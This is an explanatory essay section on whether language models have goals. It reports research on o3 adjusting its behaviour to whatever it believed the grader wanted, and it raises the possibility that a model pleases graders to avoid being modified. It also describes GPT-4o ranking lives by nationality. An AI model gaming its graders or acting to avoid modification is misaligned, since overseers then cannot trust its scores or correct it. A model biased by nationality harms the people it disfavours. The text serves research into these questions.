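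The results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. They may not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released, because the versions tested had no safety training. They also don't show that the model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues point out that their method would give the same result if a model pleased the grader to protect some other aim, for example to avoid being modified. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible.

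A reward function does not automatically become the utility function of the system it trains. Levine (2026) says in *Math for AI Safety* that a trained agent often does not adopt its reward as its goal, especially in environments unlike those it was trained in. A designer who has specified a reward carefully still has to find out what goals the training produced.

### Goals, or a summary of answers?

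Mazeika and colleagues think their results show that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Besides the fit, their evidence is that the utilities extend to lotteries and open questions, and that in larger models a simple formula applied to the network's internal activity predicts choices almost as well as the fitted utilities do.

Chawla and colleagues use the word "preferences" more cautiously, to mean that a model behaves as if it had them. A good fit is weak evidence of goals by itself. Their data include two Gemma models whose judgments about city populations fit a single ranking, but this doesn't mean the models want cities to be large. Finding information about utility inside a network also doesn't show that the network uses it to choose. Changing that information and observing the model's behaviour would be a better test. Højmark and colleagues cite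 a test of this kind by Anthropic, which altered Claude Fable 5's internal representation of graders and found that the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

Levine defends attributing goals to a system when this helps predict its behaviour, but warns that the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. For example, GPT-4o might rank lives in Pakistan above lives in the United States because it values Pakistanis more, or because it assumes they are younger and have more years to live. The railway passenger's habit of taking the fast train was ambiguous in the same way.

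A thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater will chill the room it was supposed to warm. Levine also suggests that if a system noticed the change and still reached the right temperature, that would be stronger evidence of a goal. By that standard, there is little evidence of a goal in a language model that consistently states a preference for an outcome but does nothing extra to bring it about. The evidence is stronger for the late version of o3, which changed its behaviour to suit whatever it believed the grader wanted.

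Some uses don't require settling whether a model really has preferences. If a charity asks a model where to send money and the model favours one nationality, people of other nationalities lose out either way. The charity needs to know whether the ranking found in forced choices also appears in the model's advice. It can check by asking for that advice many times, changing only the nationalities.
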